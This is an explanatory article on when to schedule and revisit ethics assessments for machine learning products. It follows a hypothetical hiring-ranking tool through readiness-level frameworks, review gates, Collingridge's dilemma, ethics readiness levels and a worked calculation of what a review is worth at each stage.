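# When to Revisit the Ethics Assessment of a Machine Learning Product

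## What is an ethics review, and when in a product's development can it happen?

An ethics review of a machine learning product is a scheduled examination of whom the product could harm or wrong, and it ends in a decision to proceed, change or stop. A machine learning product is a program whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples, rather than only from rules a programmer wrote. The review produces a written record, called the ethics assessment, which later reviews can update. A team usually writes the assessment early, when it has a plan and perhaps some data but no running software, so much of the assessment is prediction. The right time to revisit the assessment depends on what the team has learned since and what it can still change.

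In law and standards, the record is usually called an "impact assessment". The practice has roots in environmental protection, human rights and privacy. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) identified 38 AI versions, available by August 2021, that gave practical guidance. They were typically built around a questionnaire or checklist, and most also covered measures for reducing harm. The review cites the International Association for Impact Assessment's definition, which requires the work to happen "while there is still an opportunity to modify" a proposal or abandon it. By this definition, a document that a team finishes when it can no longer change anything is not an impact assessment, even if it describes the product well.

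In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), participants in a brainstorming session propose possible impacts, sort them into groups and then work out how to reduce the harmful ones. The decision to proceed is a further step. ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on AI impact assessment from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), has separate clauses for the approval process and for recording and reporting.

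A hypothetical large employer plans to build a tool that ranks job applicants. It receives about 200,000 applications a year, mostly for shop and warehouse jobs, and its recruiters cannot read them all closely. An in-house team plans to train a model on ten years of applications and the resulting hiring decisions. The tool will score each new application, and recruiters will see the applicants from highest score to lowest. The tool itself will not reject anyone, but recruiters are unlikely to contact an applicant ranked 900th for 20 jobs. Most of the people it could harm are outside the company and may never learn that the tool exists.

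### Reviews that cover other ground

The employer probably holds several kinds of review already, and it would be easy to mistake one of them for an ethics review.

Research ethics boards protect the people whom researchers study. In the United States, they follow the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), which applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so tuning a product for a company's own use will often fall outside the definition. Even when a project meets the definition, boards should disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" under the rule. A board could therefore ask how the team recruited volunteers to try the ranking tool, but not what the tool might do to the job market.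 In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe this as a gap between harm to human subjects and harm to human society, and they set up a separate board at Stanford University to fill it.

Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, proposes that AI teams borrow four methods from information security: design review, threat modelling, penetration testing (a staged attack on one's own system) and incident response. In a design review, engineers examine a system's architecture and operation for risks. For an AI system, this would cover things like which information goes into the model and what happens automatically after a prediction. In threat modelling, engineers try to predict the threats a system will face. Security reviews look for ways an attacker could get in or do damage, and Galinkin would have AI teams also ask how the system itself could hurt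 people, including by distributing resources unfairly between groups. Security specialists disagree about whether design review or threat modelling should come first. Galinkin puts design review first because the threats to a system that nobody has designed yet are too broad to list usefully.

Legal compliance checks test whether a product meets particular duties. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide for a British government department, discusses two of these checks. The data protection impact assessment covers the handling of personal data, and the equality impact assessment covers public bodies' duties on race, gender and disability. The guide treats both as obligatory but incomplete, and adds a wider assessment. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, advises that a new AI system may need its own impact assessment in addition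 to the data protection and vulnerability assessments used for ordinary IT systems. For example, the employer could keep every applicant's data accurate and secure and still rank people on a quality that has little to do with the job.

An ethics review can take place during a team's regular meetings. *AI Ethics for Product Management*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, advises teams to set aside time for ethical questions in sprint planning, the regular meeting where a team chooses its next few weeks of work. This helps the team notice problems, but it counts as a review only if someone present can change or stop the work.

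### From problem choice to operation

Authors divide development into different numbers of stages. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking AI products against ethical principles, has six, with checklist questions for every principle at each stage. The Alan Turing Institute's guide, *What is the AI Project Lifecycle?*, has twelve. Seven are enough to follow the ranking tool: problem choice, data, training, testing, integration, release and operation. Real projects return to earlier stages and run several at once, and the Turing Institute's guide presents its own model only as a heuristic.

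When the team chooses a problem, it has settled on a purpose and little else. There is no system yet, so the team doesn't know how it will behave, but it can still easily change anything, including the decision to build. The team also chooses what the model will predict. The Alan Turing Institute shows why this choice matters with a very similar case, in which people may see a system as unjust if it predicts a candidate's "employability" from biased records of past hiring. At this stage, it would take only a meeting to switch to predicting how long a recruit will stay or to scoring a work sample.

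Once the team has gathered its ten years of applications, it has decided which past applicants the model will learn from. It still cannot observe the tool, but it can examine the records, and according to the Turing Institute, many biases are most obvious here. For example, the records may show that the warehouses in one region hired almost no women. Dropping a field or adding another region's records is easy now, but soon takes a lot of work. Leidner (2022) observes in *Data to Value* that cleaning and formatting the data takes 80% of the time in some projects. A team that replaces its data afterwards has to repeat much of that work.

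During training, the team chooses a learning algorithm and the features, which are the pieces of information about each applicant that the model uses. The model now produces scores, which give the team its first evidence of how the model behaves, perhaps a single figure for how often its output matches past decisions. Trying another algorithm takes some computing and a few days. Changing what the model predicts is a bigger change, since the team may need other data. The choice of algorithm also affects what the employer can later tell a rejected applicant, because more complex models are generally harder to explain.

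The team learns most quickly in testing, when it runs the model on applications it kept out of training. A careful team will also compare results between groups, or try the model on another company's applications. It might discover that the tool ranks anyone with an employment gap far down the list. By now the data is mostly fixed, but retraining without one feature is still routine, and no recruiter is yet used to working with the scores.

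The model then goes into the employer's recruitment software. Designers make consequential choices that have little to do with the model, such as how many names fit on the first screen and whether recruiters can easily look up someone near the bottom. The team can now watch recruiters use the tool for the first time. The Turing Institute warns that poor user training can lead people to distrust a reliable system or trust an unreliable one. The screen is easy to change at this stage, but changing the model means retesting everything connected to it.

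By release, the employer has set a date, told its managers and perhaps let some temporary recruiters go. It knows nearly everything it can learn about the tool without real applicants. It can still easily restrict the tool to a few kinds of job, or have a person read a sample of the low-ranked applications. Replacing the model would probably delay the release.

Once the system is in use, reviewers finally have evidence about real people: complaints, incident reports and the make-up of the employer's hires. The team can still change settings easily, and the model too if it has planned for retraining. Withdrawing the system can be harder. The Turing Institute uses the phrase "technological lock-in" for organisations that have no plan for taking a system out of service. Changes at this stage come too late for applicants who lost out in the first months.

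### Gates, test suites and deployment readiness

A gate is a point in development that a project may not pass until named reviewers approve. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) describes gates as part of a method that grades a project's maturity in numbered levels. The team presents its technical progress, the requirements, and the evidence that it has met them. The reviewers decide whether the project goes forward or back, and either pass it to the next level or give the team a list of specific tasks that remain. They also go through the organisation's ethics checklist at every review, because the panel and the people with a stake in the product change considerably during development.

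In *E-LENS*, a regulator also checks the finished assessment and sends it back to the supplier until no violations remain. Most guidance has much weaker enforcement. In the 38 documents they analysed, Stahl and colleagues found little mention of penalties for omitting an assessment.

A test suite is a stored set of automatic checks that a team runs on a system each time the system changes. For the ranking tool, one check might confirm that the same application always gets the same score, and another might fail if accuracy falls below a fixed level. Leidner wants teams to design their evaluation very early, before they clean the data, and to write the software that runs it at about the same time. The team then divides its labelled examples, using most for training. Often, another 10% to 20% are used for regular automatic runs, in which people see the scores but never the individual cases,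 and a similar share is kept for a single run at the end. Reviewers who meet after the suite exists can read test results instead of relying on the team's intentions, but the results cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check.

Deployment readiness is how far the team has shown that a system works in its final form, in the setting where people will use it. A test suite can exist long before that. The ranking tool might pass every check on a developer's computer in March but still have no link to live applications in June, and no recruiters who know how to use it.

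### Products that start from someone else's model

Many teams never go through the early stages because another company has already done that work. The employer might buy its ranking tool from a vendor that has chosen what to predict, collected the data and trained the model. Or it might take a pretrained language model, which another company has trained on a large body of text it collected, and instruct it to compare applications with job descriptions. The employer's team could have a working demonstration within days, so the product may be nearly ready for use by the time of its first review.

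In its guide, the Alan Turing Institute holds that teams remain accountable for systems they buy and should learn as much as is feasible about the earlier stages of development. They may not learn much, because companies behind generative AI (models that produce text or images) normally reveal very little about their training data, as the same guide notes. Reviewers then have to work with the information they can get. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, tags each risk with the stage at which it appears or is easiest to assess, because the opportunity to assess it depends on access to data as well as on the stage.

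However, a late point in the model's life can still be early for the buyer. Before signing a contract, the employer can decline the purchase at almost no cost. If the vendor allows a trial, the employer can also test a finished tool, which an in-house team at the start of a project cannot do. Under the guidance that Stahl and colleagues reviewed, a purchased system should be assessed before acquisition if possible, and otherwise before deployment.

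### One review or several

An organisation can hold one review at the start, hold one before launch, or return to the same assessment several times.

Stanford's board, for example, reviews each project once, at the start. In its first year it examined 41 research proposals, and the funding programme released no money until the researchers had completed the process. Bernstein and colleagues argue that researchers should reflect at this point, before they "ossify any decisions" about data, models or evaluation. That is a good argument for research grants, where the board has leverage because funding depends on its review. A panel that reviewed the ranking tool only at this stage would have assessed the plan for the tool, but not the tool itself.

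With a single review before launch, the employer would have plenty of evidence but little room to act on it. This is a familiar dilemma, since an earlier review would leave more room for changes but have less evidence to go on. Bernstein and colleagues make much the same complaint about academic conferences that ask for ethics content in submitted papers, because the research is already over by then.

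Leidner schedules two ethics reviews. Ethics Review I takes place around the time of project planning and assesses whether the project and its output are morally objectionable. Ethics Review II takes place immediately before deployment and looks at questionable functions and at emergent properties such as discrimination, which nobody could have observed at the start. Projects that end as research skip the second review. Because the two reviews cover different questions, a team could complete the second without looking at what it wrote for the first.

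Reviewing the same assessment repeatedly closes that gap. The Turing Institute's template has sections for design, development and deployment, and in the deployment section the team records what has changed since earlier versions. If the ranking tool's team had written at the design stage that gaps in employment would not affect the ranking, it would have to compare that claim with the test results. ISO also recommends assessment from design through to monitoring after release, with updates as needed.

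Reviewers do not need to ask every question at every review. *Impact Matters!* (2026), an audit method for sustainability and the public interest, maps its criteria onto the stages of development to show when each is most relevant. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) is stricter and limits each assessment to the information available at that stage. A design-stage assessment would draw on the architecture, the training data and the intended use. Incident reports and actual patterns of use would be added once the product is in operation. Under that rule, the first version of the ranking tool's assessment would leave open how recruiters react to the scores, which a team might otherwise guess.

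How often to repeat the review is less settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) recommends that an assessment ideally follow every stage, but lets the exact frequency depend on practical constraints, the organisation and how the system is used. For the ranking tool, an assessment after every stage would mean seven reviews, each requiring a panel and an updated record. An employer that can manage only two or three has to choose which stages they should follow.

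## How do readiness levels schedule ethics reviews?

When to hold ethics reviews can depend on how mature the product is. NASA, the US space agency, grades technologies on nine readiness levels, from a basic idea to a system in operation. *A Semiautomated Classification System for Producing Service Directories*, a study of software for health and social care, lists all nine. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported basic principles. At level 4, a component works in a laboratory, and at level 7, a prototype works in space. At level 9, a system has worked on a successful mission.

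Lavin and Renard (2020) adapted this scale to machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They thought machine learning teams rushed from training to release, but that NASA's full process would be overkill. Their version had ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, and scheduled ethics only at Level 4, where an organisation with an ethics review process should ideally use it.

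Lavin and 14 co-authors expanded the idea in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, a 2021 preprint. They added a second ethics review at Level 6, a third at Level 7 and an ethics checklist at every gate. The revised version, published in *Nature Communications* in October 2022, renamed Level 8 from "Flight-ready" to "Mission-ready" and kept the ethics schedule.

### The ten levels

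The table below follows the journal version. For some levels, the paper describes the working group more precisely than the review panel, so the third column includes both.

| Level | Main work | People involved | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics, early ideas | Head of the research team | Sound hypotheses and a research plan |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample data | Fellow researchers | Rigorous early experiments |
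| 2. Proof of principle | Runs on simulated or public benchmark data | Research and development team | Reproducible evidence for its research claims |
| 3. System development | Cleaner prototype code with tests | Applied AI specialists and engineers join | Sound software practice; recorded versions of models and data |
| 4. Proof of concept | Trials on real data for possible uses | Product managers and others outside research join | A useful application; adequate data, privacy and security |
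| 5. Capability | Handover from research to product | An interdisciplinary group | Research requirements met, product requirements drafted |
| 6. Application development | Product-quality code for a particular use | Engineers, product managers, designers | Code quality, clear product requirements, legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Connection to existing systems | Infrastructure engineers, applied AI engineers, quality assurance | Sound data pipelines and test suites |
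| 8. Mission-ready | Trials of the final form | Representatives of everyone with a stake | Evidence for every technical and product requirement |
| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and updates | Owners and other stakeholders | Continued performance |

Few companies begin at Level 0. A team using an off-the-shelf model could start at Level 3, and the team building the ranking tool would probably do the same. Once a project has started, it cannot skip levels. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* describes the usual practice in industry as taking a pretrained model, adjusting it to the company's data and jumping to deployment, which skips Levels 5 to 7.

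A system's level is the lowest level of any of its essential parts. If the ranking model has reached Level 7 but the screen that recruiters will use is still a Level 4 prototype, the whole tool is at Level 4.

### The ethics timetable

By Level 4, the team knows roughly what the model can do and which data it uses. Lavin and his co-authors therefore want every organisation to discuss ethics at this point, including how the team collected the data and whether the model could harm or discriminate against anyone. In many organisations, this is also when people outside research first see the project. The ranking tool's panel would have scores for real past job applications and would then decide whether to develop the tool for use. Projects often pause after Level 4 until the organisation has the resources to continue, so it would not be unusual for the employer to leave the tool there.

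At Level 5, the organisation commits money and staff to turning the technology into a product. This gate is deliberately hard to pass, but the framework doesn't schedule a special ethics discussion here, only the checklist used at every gate. A panel that hurried through the checklist could commit the employer to the ranking tool without having considered its ethics carefully since the Level 4 discussion.

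By the Level 6 ethics revisit, the product is closer to real use, so the panel can discuss a ranked list of warehouse applicants and the recruiter who will read it, whereas the Level 4 panel could discuss only scores. The team now decides where the model will run and whether to restrict it, for example by letting it only advise a system that follows fixed rules. If users need explanations of the model's output, the team must build them and test them with those users, since an explanation that helps an engineer may not help a recruiter. Legal compliance is mandatory at this gate.

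At Level 7, engineers connect the product to existing systems. They also build many of its tests, including slice tests, which report results separately for a subgroup or situation. The review concentrates on the data pipelines and test suites, and the group should "also emphasize ethical considerations". The paper's brief explanation is that, with many test suites in place, the group may be able to deal with ethics better at this level than close to shipping.

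The launch date stays open until the end of Level 8, when the panel decides whether to deploy the product "and when". By then the team has shown that the product works in its final form, partly through shadow tests, in which a system runs on live data without its output affecting anyone. The panel now represents everyone with a stake, and it checks the evidence for each technical and product requirement. The paper's description of this review doesn't mention ethics. An ethical concern will come up through the checklist, or because somebody has already written it into the requirements. For example, if the Level 7 panel had required the ranking tool to treat employment gaps neutrally, the Level 8 panel would check that along with the other requirements.

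At Level 9, which has no final gate, owners and other stakeholders repeat the review at regular intervals that depend on the system and its field. They can recommend sending parts of the product back to an earlier level.

An employer with time for only three full ethics reviews could follow this timetable and hold them at Levels 4, 6 and 7. However, the timetable suits a research project better than the ranking tool. A new algorithm may have no application before Level 4, so reviewers can say little about whom it could harm. The ranking tool has a purpose from the first day, and the team decides what the model will predict long before any proof of concept. Until then, only the framework's checklist and the project's record cover ethics, and the reviewers are mostly researchers and engineers.

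Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe a newer eleven-level scale by Müller and colleagues that puts more of this work first. A team must define the problem in its own field, audit the data and check compliance before any technical work. That would suit the employer better, since the prediction target is still easy to change at that stage.

### The checklist and the project card

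The panel changes at each gate, so different people answer the ethics checklist. At Level 0, the only reviewer is the head of the research team. At Level 8, the ranking tool's panel might include recruiters, lawyers and perhaps someone who can speak for applicants. A researcher asked how the tool could hurt people may think of a data leak, while a recruiter may know that nobody scrolls past the second screen, so applicants ranked lower are never seen.

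Each organisation writes its own checklist. The framework's public repository, *Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, includes an example from a 200-person company with clients in healthcare, retail and the car industry. The company's ethics council drafted it, all the company's teams commented, and the executives and board approved it. The first part has 19 questions for any new project, many about personal data and consent. The second has 15 questions that the team must answer after development, each in a paragraph. These cover whether the team has compared error rates between groups of users, whether people harmed by the results have a means of redress, and whether the company can shut the software down. The third part sets out company policy, including which clients and uses to refuse.

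These are reasonable questions, but the example splits them into only two stages, before and after development, while the framework has a gate at every level. The example also doesn't specify which questions a Level 4 panel should be able to answer, or which answers should stop a project. Another company could write five vague questions and still follow the framework.

The answers go with the project on a "TRL Card", which the team starts at the end of Level 0 and updates at each level. The card lists the owners, the reviewers, the current level, and the versions of the code, model and data. It also records what often stays in the developers' heads, such as assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases where the model fails. The team must report ethical considerations on the card at every level, usually with a link to the full checklist. Each card also links to those from earlier levels,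 so a Level 7 panel can look up what the Level 4 panel knew. The repository's sample cards end with a short debrief on what the team postponed or dropped.

A card can still contain very little detail about ethics. In the repository, the "Ethics checks?" entry is "WIP" (work in progress) on a Level 4 card for an optimisation algorithm, and "Yes" on a Level 8 card for a solar panel control system that uses it. Both entries link to a checklist. Lavin and Renard published an earlier solar panel card with three short sentences on ethics, stating that the data is free of bias, that running the algorithms causes very few carbon emissions, and that the company has completed its checklist. That may be enough for solar panels, but on the ranking tool's card, a bare statement that the data had no biases would be useless because the next review panel couldn't tell what anyone had looked for.

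### The risk score

The team also calculates a risk score for each technical and product requirement:

risk = p(failure) × value

Here p(failure) is the probability that something fails, and value is a whole number from 1 to 10 rating how much the component matters. The score ranges from 0 to 10. The calculation is meant to expose weaknesses in the machine learning that other layers of software might hide.

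Suppose the ranking tool has to load its list within two seconds. The team gives this requirement a 30% chance of failure and a value of 3, so the risk is 0.9. The tool also has to read applications from a text-only form that some blind applicants use. The team gives this requirement a 10% chance of failure and a value of 9, so it gets the same risk score, even though failing to read the form would deny blind applicants their chance of a job, while a slow list would annoy recruiters.

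The second score also depends on what the team means by value. If the team measures value by the share of applications that use the form, it might choose 2 instead of 9, and the risk would fall to 0.2. The formula doesn't account for who bears the harm or whether they agreed to the risk. The team is supposed to use its risk table to find the situations and subgroups that need testing at Level 7, so a group with a low score may not get a slice test.

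A product can cause harm even when it works as specified. For example, a hiring tool that copies ten years of biased decisions could meet every requirement the team wrote. Its risk score would be low unless those requirements included fair treatment.

### Sending a project back

A switchback is a planned return of a project, or part of it, to an earlier readiness level. A component that drops from Level 5 to Level 3, for example, must pass the Level 3 reviews again and meet the requirements of each level on the way back up. Training the model on more data does not by itself count as a switchback. A panel with an ethical concern can use a switchback instead of approving or cancelling the product.

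*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* describes three kinds:

- A discovery switchback happens when the team finds a technical gap. For example, an image model might work only with a type of camera that the final product won't always have, so the team has to repeat the proof of concept with a cheaper one.
- A review switchback happens when a panel sends a component back, commonly from Level 6 or 7 to Level 4. The reason is often a change in business priorities or funding.
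- An embedded switchback is built into the process, so nobody has to argue for it. One takes a proof of concept from Level 4 back to Level 2 for more research, and others apply to products already in use.

An ethics panel would normally need a review switchback to send a project back to an earlier level. If slice tests at Level 7 showed that the ranking tool marked down women who applied for warehouse jobs, the panel could return the model to Level 4 and reopen the discussion about its training data. None of the paper's five case studies involves a project that went back because of an ethical finding, so it is unclear how often panels would use a switchback this way.

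The paper is inconsistent about how far back a system must go after deployment. Its description of Level 9 requires any changed component to return to Level 7 or earlier, while its list of embedded switchbacks includes a return from Level 9 to Level 4. For the ranking tool, a return to Level 7 would repeat the ethics discussion alongside the tests. A return to Level 4 would also reopen the question of whether the employer should have the tool at all. An organisation that adopts the framework would have to choose between these rules, or decide which changes are big enough to require a return to Level 4.

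A project also shouldn't go back to a level that its team never completed, because the team may lack the skills for it. If the employer had bought its model and started at Level 4, it could not use a switchback to redo the vendor's research. It would have to find another model or persuade the vendor to fix the problem.

### The brain-tissue example

The paper's most detailed medical case is a tool that helps specialists examine images of brain tissue for cancer. At Levels 0 and 1, the work was mathematics with no medical purpose. The researchers were studying curved geometric spaces and found that one kind arranges unlabelled data into a natural hierarchy. Reviewers suggested trying it on images. At Level 2, the team tested the idea on artificial data, and it looked promising for spotting unusual images.

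Between Levels 3 and 5, the team chose two applications, brain tissue and defects in metal surfaces. Following the reviews, the product had to give users results they could interpret, show how uncertain those results were, and involve a human expert. Checks on data management also raised a concern about feedback loops, because specialists might mostly give the tool the slides they found difficult, which would gradually skew the data it learned from. The team brought in experts from the field early and planned tests with this in mind.

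The Level 4 card in the 2021 preprint reports accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. Its ethics entry states that the datasets are anonymised and that the software runs without metadata, and it refers to the company's ethics checklist. A later panel that read only this entry would miss the information that would probably matter most to a patient, which is elsewhere on the card. The training images and the images in use must come from exactly the same sensors, and a change of image source means retraining the full model. The card also requires a human expert and warns that nobody has validated the model for other diseases.

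The card is partly an illustration. It lists the product's owner and reviewer as "S. Wozniak / S. Jobs", after the founders of Apple, as does the solar panel card from 2020. The card shows what a record could contain, but it is weak evidence that a real review panel used one.

At Level 6, the medical project split in two. Product work continued while researchers looked for better ways to process the data and asked clinicians for feedback. The team then handed the tool to a pharmaceutical company, which took it through Levels 7 to 9 and integrated it into its own software. That company was therefore responsible for the Level 7 ethics discussion, the decision to deploy and the recurring review. The paper credits its documentation with making the transfer easier, which is plausible because a new owner with different scanners could learn from the card that the model needed retraining. But the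 paper doesn't report what the company's panels asked or decided, or whether they used the same checklist.

The metal-inspection version followed the ordinary path through the readiness levels. Images differed so much between sites that they changed the balance between false alarms and missed defects, and the team added a check for this to its automatic tests. The team also found that returning from Level 9 to Level 4 helped it incorporate feedback from the field.

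### Evidence and use by others

Lavin and his co-authors call the framework "proven", but their evidence consists of case studies from their own work. They state in the journal article that they generated and analysed no datasets for it. The cases have no comparison group, even where they make claims about what would have happened without the framework. In a project to detect meteors on camera, for example, they credit a mixed panel at Level 4 with helping the team deal with unbalanced data, and suggest that the team would probably have overlooked the solution without the panel. That may be true, but an ordinary meeting with the same people might have worked as well. They are more modest about the framework's limits, comparing it to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot" and accepting that the full process may be overkill for simple uses.

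In a Mayo Clinic Laboratories teaching exercise, readers judge the maturity of a healthcare system from its documentation, and the correct answer is Level 4. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a review of research on surgical AI, grades studies with its own adaptation of NASA's original nine-level scale. Both examples use the levels to judge maturity, so they don't test the ethics timetable.

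Vasquez and colleagues merged the framework with two others in August 2026. They point out that it depends on internal documents, which outsiders rarely see. Someone who read a public description of the ranking tool could not tell whether a Level 7 panel had discussed ethics. On their own nine-level scale, a group of AI language models assesses a project from a written description alone. Evidence of a problem, such as doubts about whether the developers may legally use the data, limits the level a project can reach. If the description doesn't mention the subject, the level stays the same. This approach makes projects easier to compare, but it doesn't lower a company's rating for keeping quiet about a problem, and it doesn't schedule ethics reviews.

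Other critics think maturity is the wrong thing to measure, or not enough on its own. Vasquez and colleagues describe interviews by Browne and colleagues in which defence experts considered the classic NASA scale ineffective for AI. Browne's group proposed minimum standards for areas such as governance and human readiness, and found that a commercially mature product at NASA's level 9 could score as low as 1 on the new scale. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) objects that the NASA scale doesn't systematically consider whether society is ready for a technology.

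*Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) similarly argues that readiness levels grade the technology but not the institutional conditions for using it, such as human oversight. Lavin's framework partly addresses this by bringing users and other stakeholders into the later reviews. Still, the ranking tool could meet every technical requirement at Level 8 in an office where three recruiters handle 200,000 applications a year. If the employer relies on the recruiters to catch the tool's mistakes, the panel also needs to ask how many low-ranked applications they have time to read.

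## Why reopen an assessment once tests exist?

The brief case for discussing ethics at Level 7 in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, that tests exist and shipping is still some way off, rests on four premises:

1. Early reviewers have to guess how the product will behave.
2. Tests replace some of these guesses with observations.
3. The team can still afford to change the product.
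4. The pressure to ship has not yet reached its height.

At the design stage, the ranking tool's reviewers could guess that ten years of hiring decisions contain some bias, but they could not know that a six-month employment gap moves an otherwise identical application down 400 places. A test could measure that effect in minutes. Tests can replace only some of the guesses, however. Lavin and his co-authors accept that nobody can anticipate every problem with real-world data, such as a supplier changing its format without warning.

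The review should wait until the tests have run on something close to the real model, because having a test suite doesn't mean the timing is right. A team might write its tests before it has a model, as Leidner recommends, and learn nothing about the product for months. It might also write them in the last week before launch, when it has no time to act on the results.

Lavin and his co-authors reason similarly about an engineering decision at Level 6, when the team decides how and where the model will run. A team that decides too early doesn't yet know the requirements, and one that decides too late may have to make changes that delay the release or cause it to fail. Their paper doesn't extend this reasoning to ethics, but the reasoning applies there too. The premise about pressure is harder to judge by reasoning alone, because it depends on how managers behave before a launch.

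### Collingridge's dilemma

The conflict between knowing enough to act and still being able to act long predates machine learning products. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can control it but doesn't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

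In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions in Collingridge's argument, which concern time, knowledge and the power to act. They also note that he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean and mentions ethics only in passing. The dilemma therefore explains why it is difficult to time a review, but it can't be used to set a date for one.

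Collingridge was also writing about much bigger things than a ranking tool. He asked how society could control nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. The employer's panel works inside the organisation building the product, so it can see test results that a regulator or an applicant cannot. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people turn it into artefacts, deploy it, scale it up and make it part of social and economic life. Once the tests are running, the ranking tool is an artefact, but nobody has deployed it. The panel can learn how the tool scores applications before the employer depends on it, but can't yet see what recruiters will do with those scores after a year.

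Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to make decisions corrigible, meaning that people could discover and correct a mistake quickly and cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the decision is wrong. The employer could apply this by renting a ranking tool for one region before building its own. Collingridge also wanted debate about a technology to continue as long as possible, which supports returning to an assessment.

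Early reviewers can still draw on some knowledge. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge thought knowledge of similar past decisions could help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the new technology. The ranking tool's first panel could look at what happened when other employers trained models on their own hiring records. The panel would then know what to look for, though it would still have to guess how large the effect would be in its own company.

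*Ethics Readiness of Technology* objects to relying on later correction because designers need some foresight to know which parts of a technology to keep flexible, so they face the original problem again. In practice, flexibility often means periodic evaluation with little ability to adapt. For example, an employer that schedules a second ethics review but signs a five-year contract for the ranking tool has little room to act on what the review finds.

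### Ethics Readiness Levels

Eline de Jong, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposes asking different ethical questions as a technology matures. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, she defines "ethics readiness" as how prepared a technology is for detailed ethical scrutiny. An idea on paper has low ethics readiness because it has few details to examine.

She distinguishes outcomes-oriented ethics, which considers a technology's possible consequences, from meaning-oriented ethics, which considers how people imagine the technology. This includes the promises they make for it, the assumptions behind those promises and who gets to shape them. The second approach needs less prediction because the promises already exist. At the design stage, someone could ask why the employer believes its past decisions identified the best applicants, without predicting how a model will score them.

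De Jong matches these approaches to the nine-level readiness scale that the European Commission uses. The last column gives example questions about the ranking tool.

| Technology readiness | Ethics readiness | Suitable approach | Question about the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | Low | Mainly meaning-oriented | Who decided what makes a good applicant, and did any applicants take part? |
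| Levels 4–6 | Middle | Meaning-oriented, with more attention to outcomes | Which groups might this prototype rank lower? |
| Levels 7–9 | High | Mainly outcomes-oriented | How far down the list do people with employment gaps fall? |

The Commission's level numbers don't exactly match those of Lavin and his co-authors. Developers demonstrate a technology in its working environment at the Commission's Levels 7 and 8, whereas Lavin's Level 7 covers integration and testing. A review at that point would probably fall near the boundary between de Jong's middle and high groups. Reviewers could ask detailed questions about outcomes but would not yet have much evidence from real use.

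High ethics readiness means only that people can examine a technology in detail, not that the technology is ethically acceptable. A detailed examination may show that the employer should abandon the tool. De Jong also argues that it is never too early to consider ethics in general, although it can be too early for particular questions. Her scale therefore supports a second review with more specific questions, but gives no reason to postpone the first. If the employer waited for test results before asking about the tool's purpose, most of the work that depended on the answer would already be done.

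Her main example is quantum technology. Quantum computers are still at an early stage, while quantum sensors are much closer to practical use. Yet she finds that the ethics literature focuses on computers and relatively neglects sensors. Speculation about a dramatic future can distract from a product that people will soon use.

De Jong allows an exception for very severe harms. A large quantum computer could break widely used encryption, and organisations are already preparing for this even though nobody has built such a machine. She thinks this might justify detailed work on outcomes at a low level of readiness, provided that expectations about the technology are realistic and well supported. The design panel has a different reason to ask about the ranking tool's outcomes early. The product is new, but hiring software and biased hiring records are familiar, so the panel can make more informed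 predictions than de Jong's lowest readiness levels suggest.

The scale is also quite coarse. It has three groups of levels and doesn't specify what finding should stop a project. De Jong presents it as a starting point. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) instead applies three philosophical traditions at each stage of development and includes triggers for reassessment. It criticises most guidelines for lacking concrete thresholds for intervention, a criticism that also applies to de Jong's scale.

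### A worked calculation

The employer could compare possible review dates by estimating what each review is worth. The numbers in this example are fictional, and their unit is the cost of one review.

value = q × d × (H − F) − c

Here q is the chance that the ranking tool has a serious flaw, and d is the chance that reviewers find the flaw if it exists. H is the harm the flaw would cause after launch, F is the cost of repairing it, and c is the cost of the review. If the reviewers find the flaw, which happens with probability q × d, the employer pays F to prevent H, for a net benefit of H − F. The employer pays c whether or not the reviewers find anything.

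Suppose that q = 0.2, H = 100 and c = 1. The other two numbers depend on when the review takes place, because reviewers find more flaws as they get more evidence, but repairs become more expensive.

| Time of review | d | F | Value of a single review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 98 − 1 = 2.92 |
| Once tests exist | 0.6 | 15 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 85 − 1 = 9.2 |
| Just before launch | 0.7 | 50 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 50 − 1 = 6 |

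An employer that could hold only one review would do best to hold it once tests exist. A review just before launch would find slightly more flaws, but each repair would cost more than three times as much. If a repair just before launch cost less than about 27 instead of 50, waiting until then would be better.

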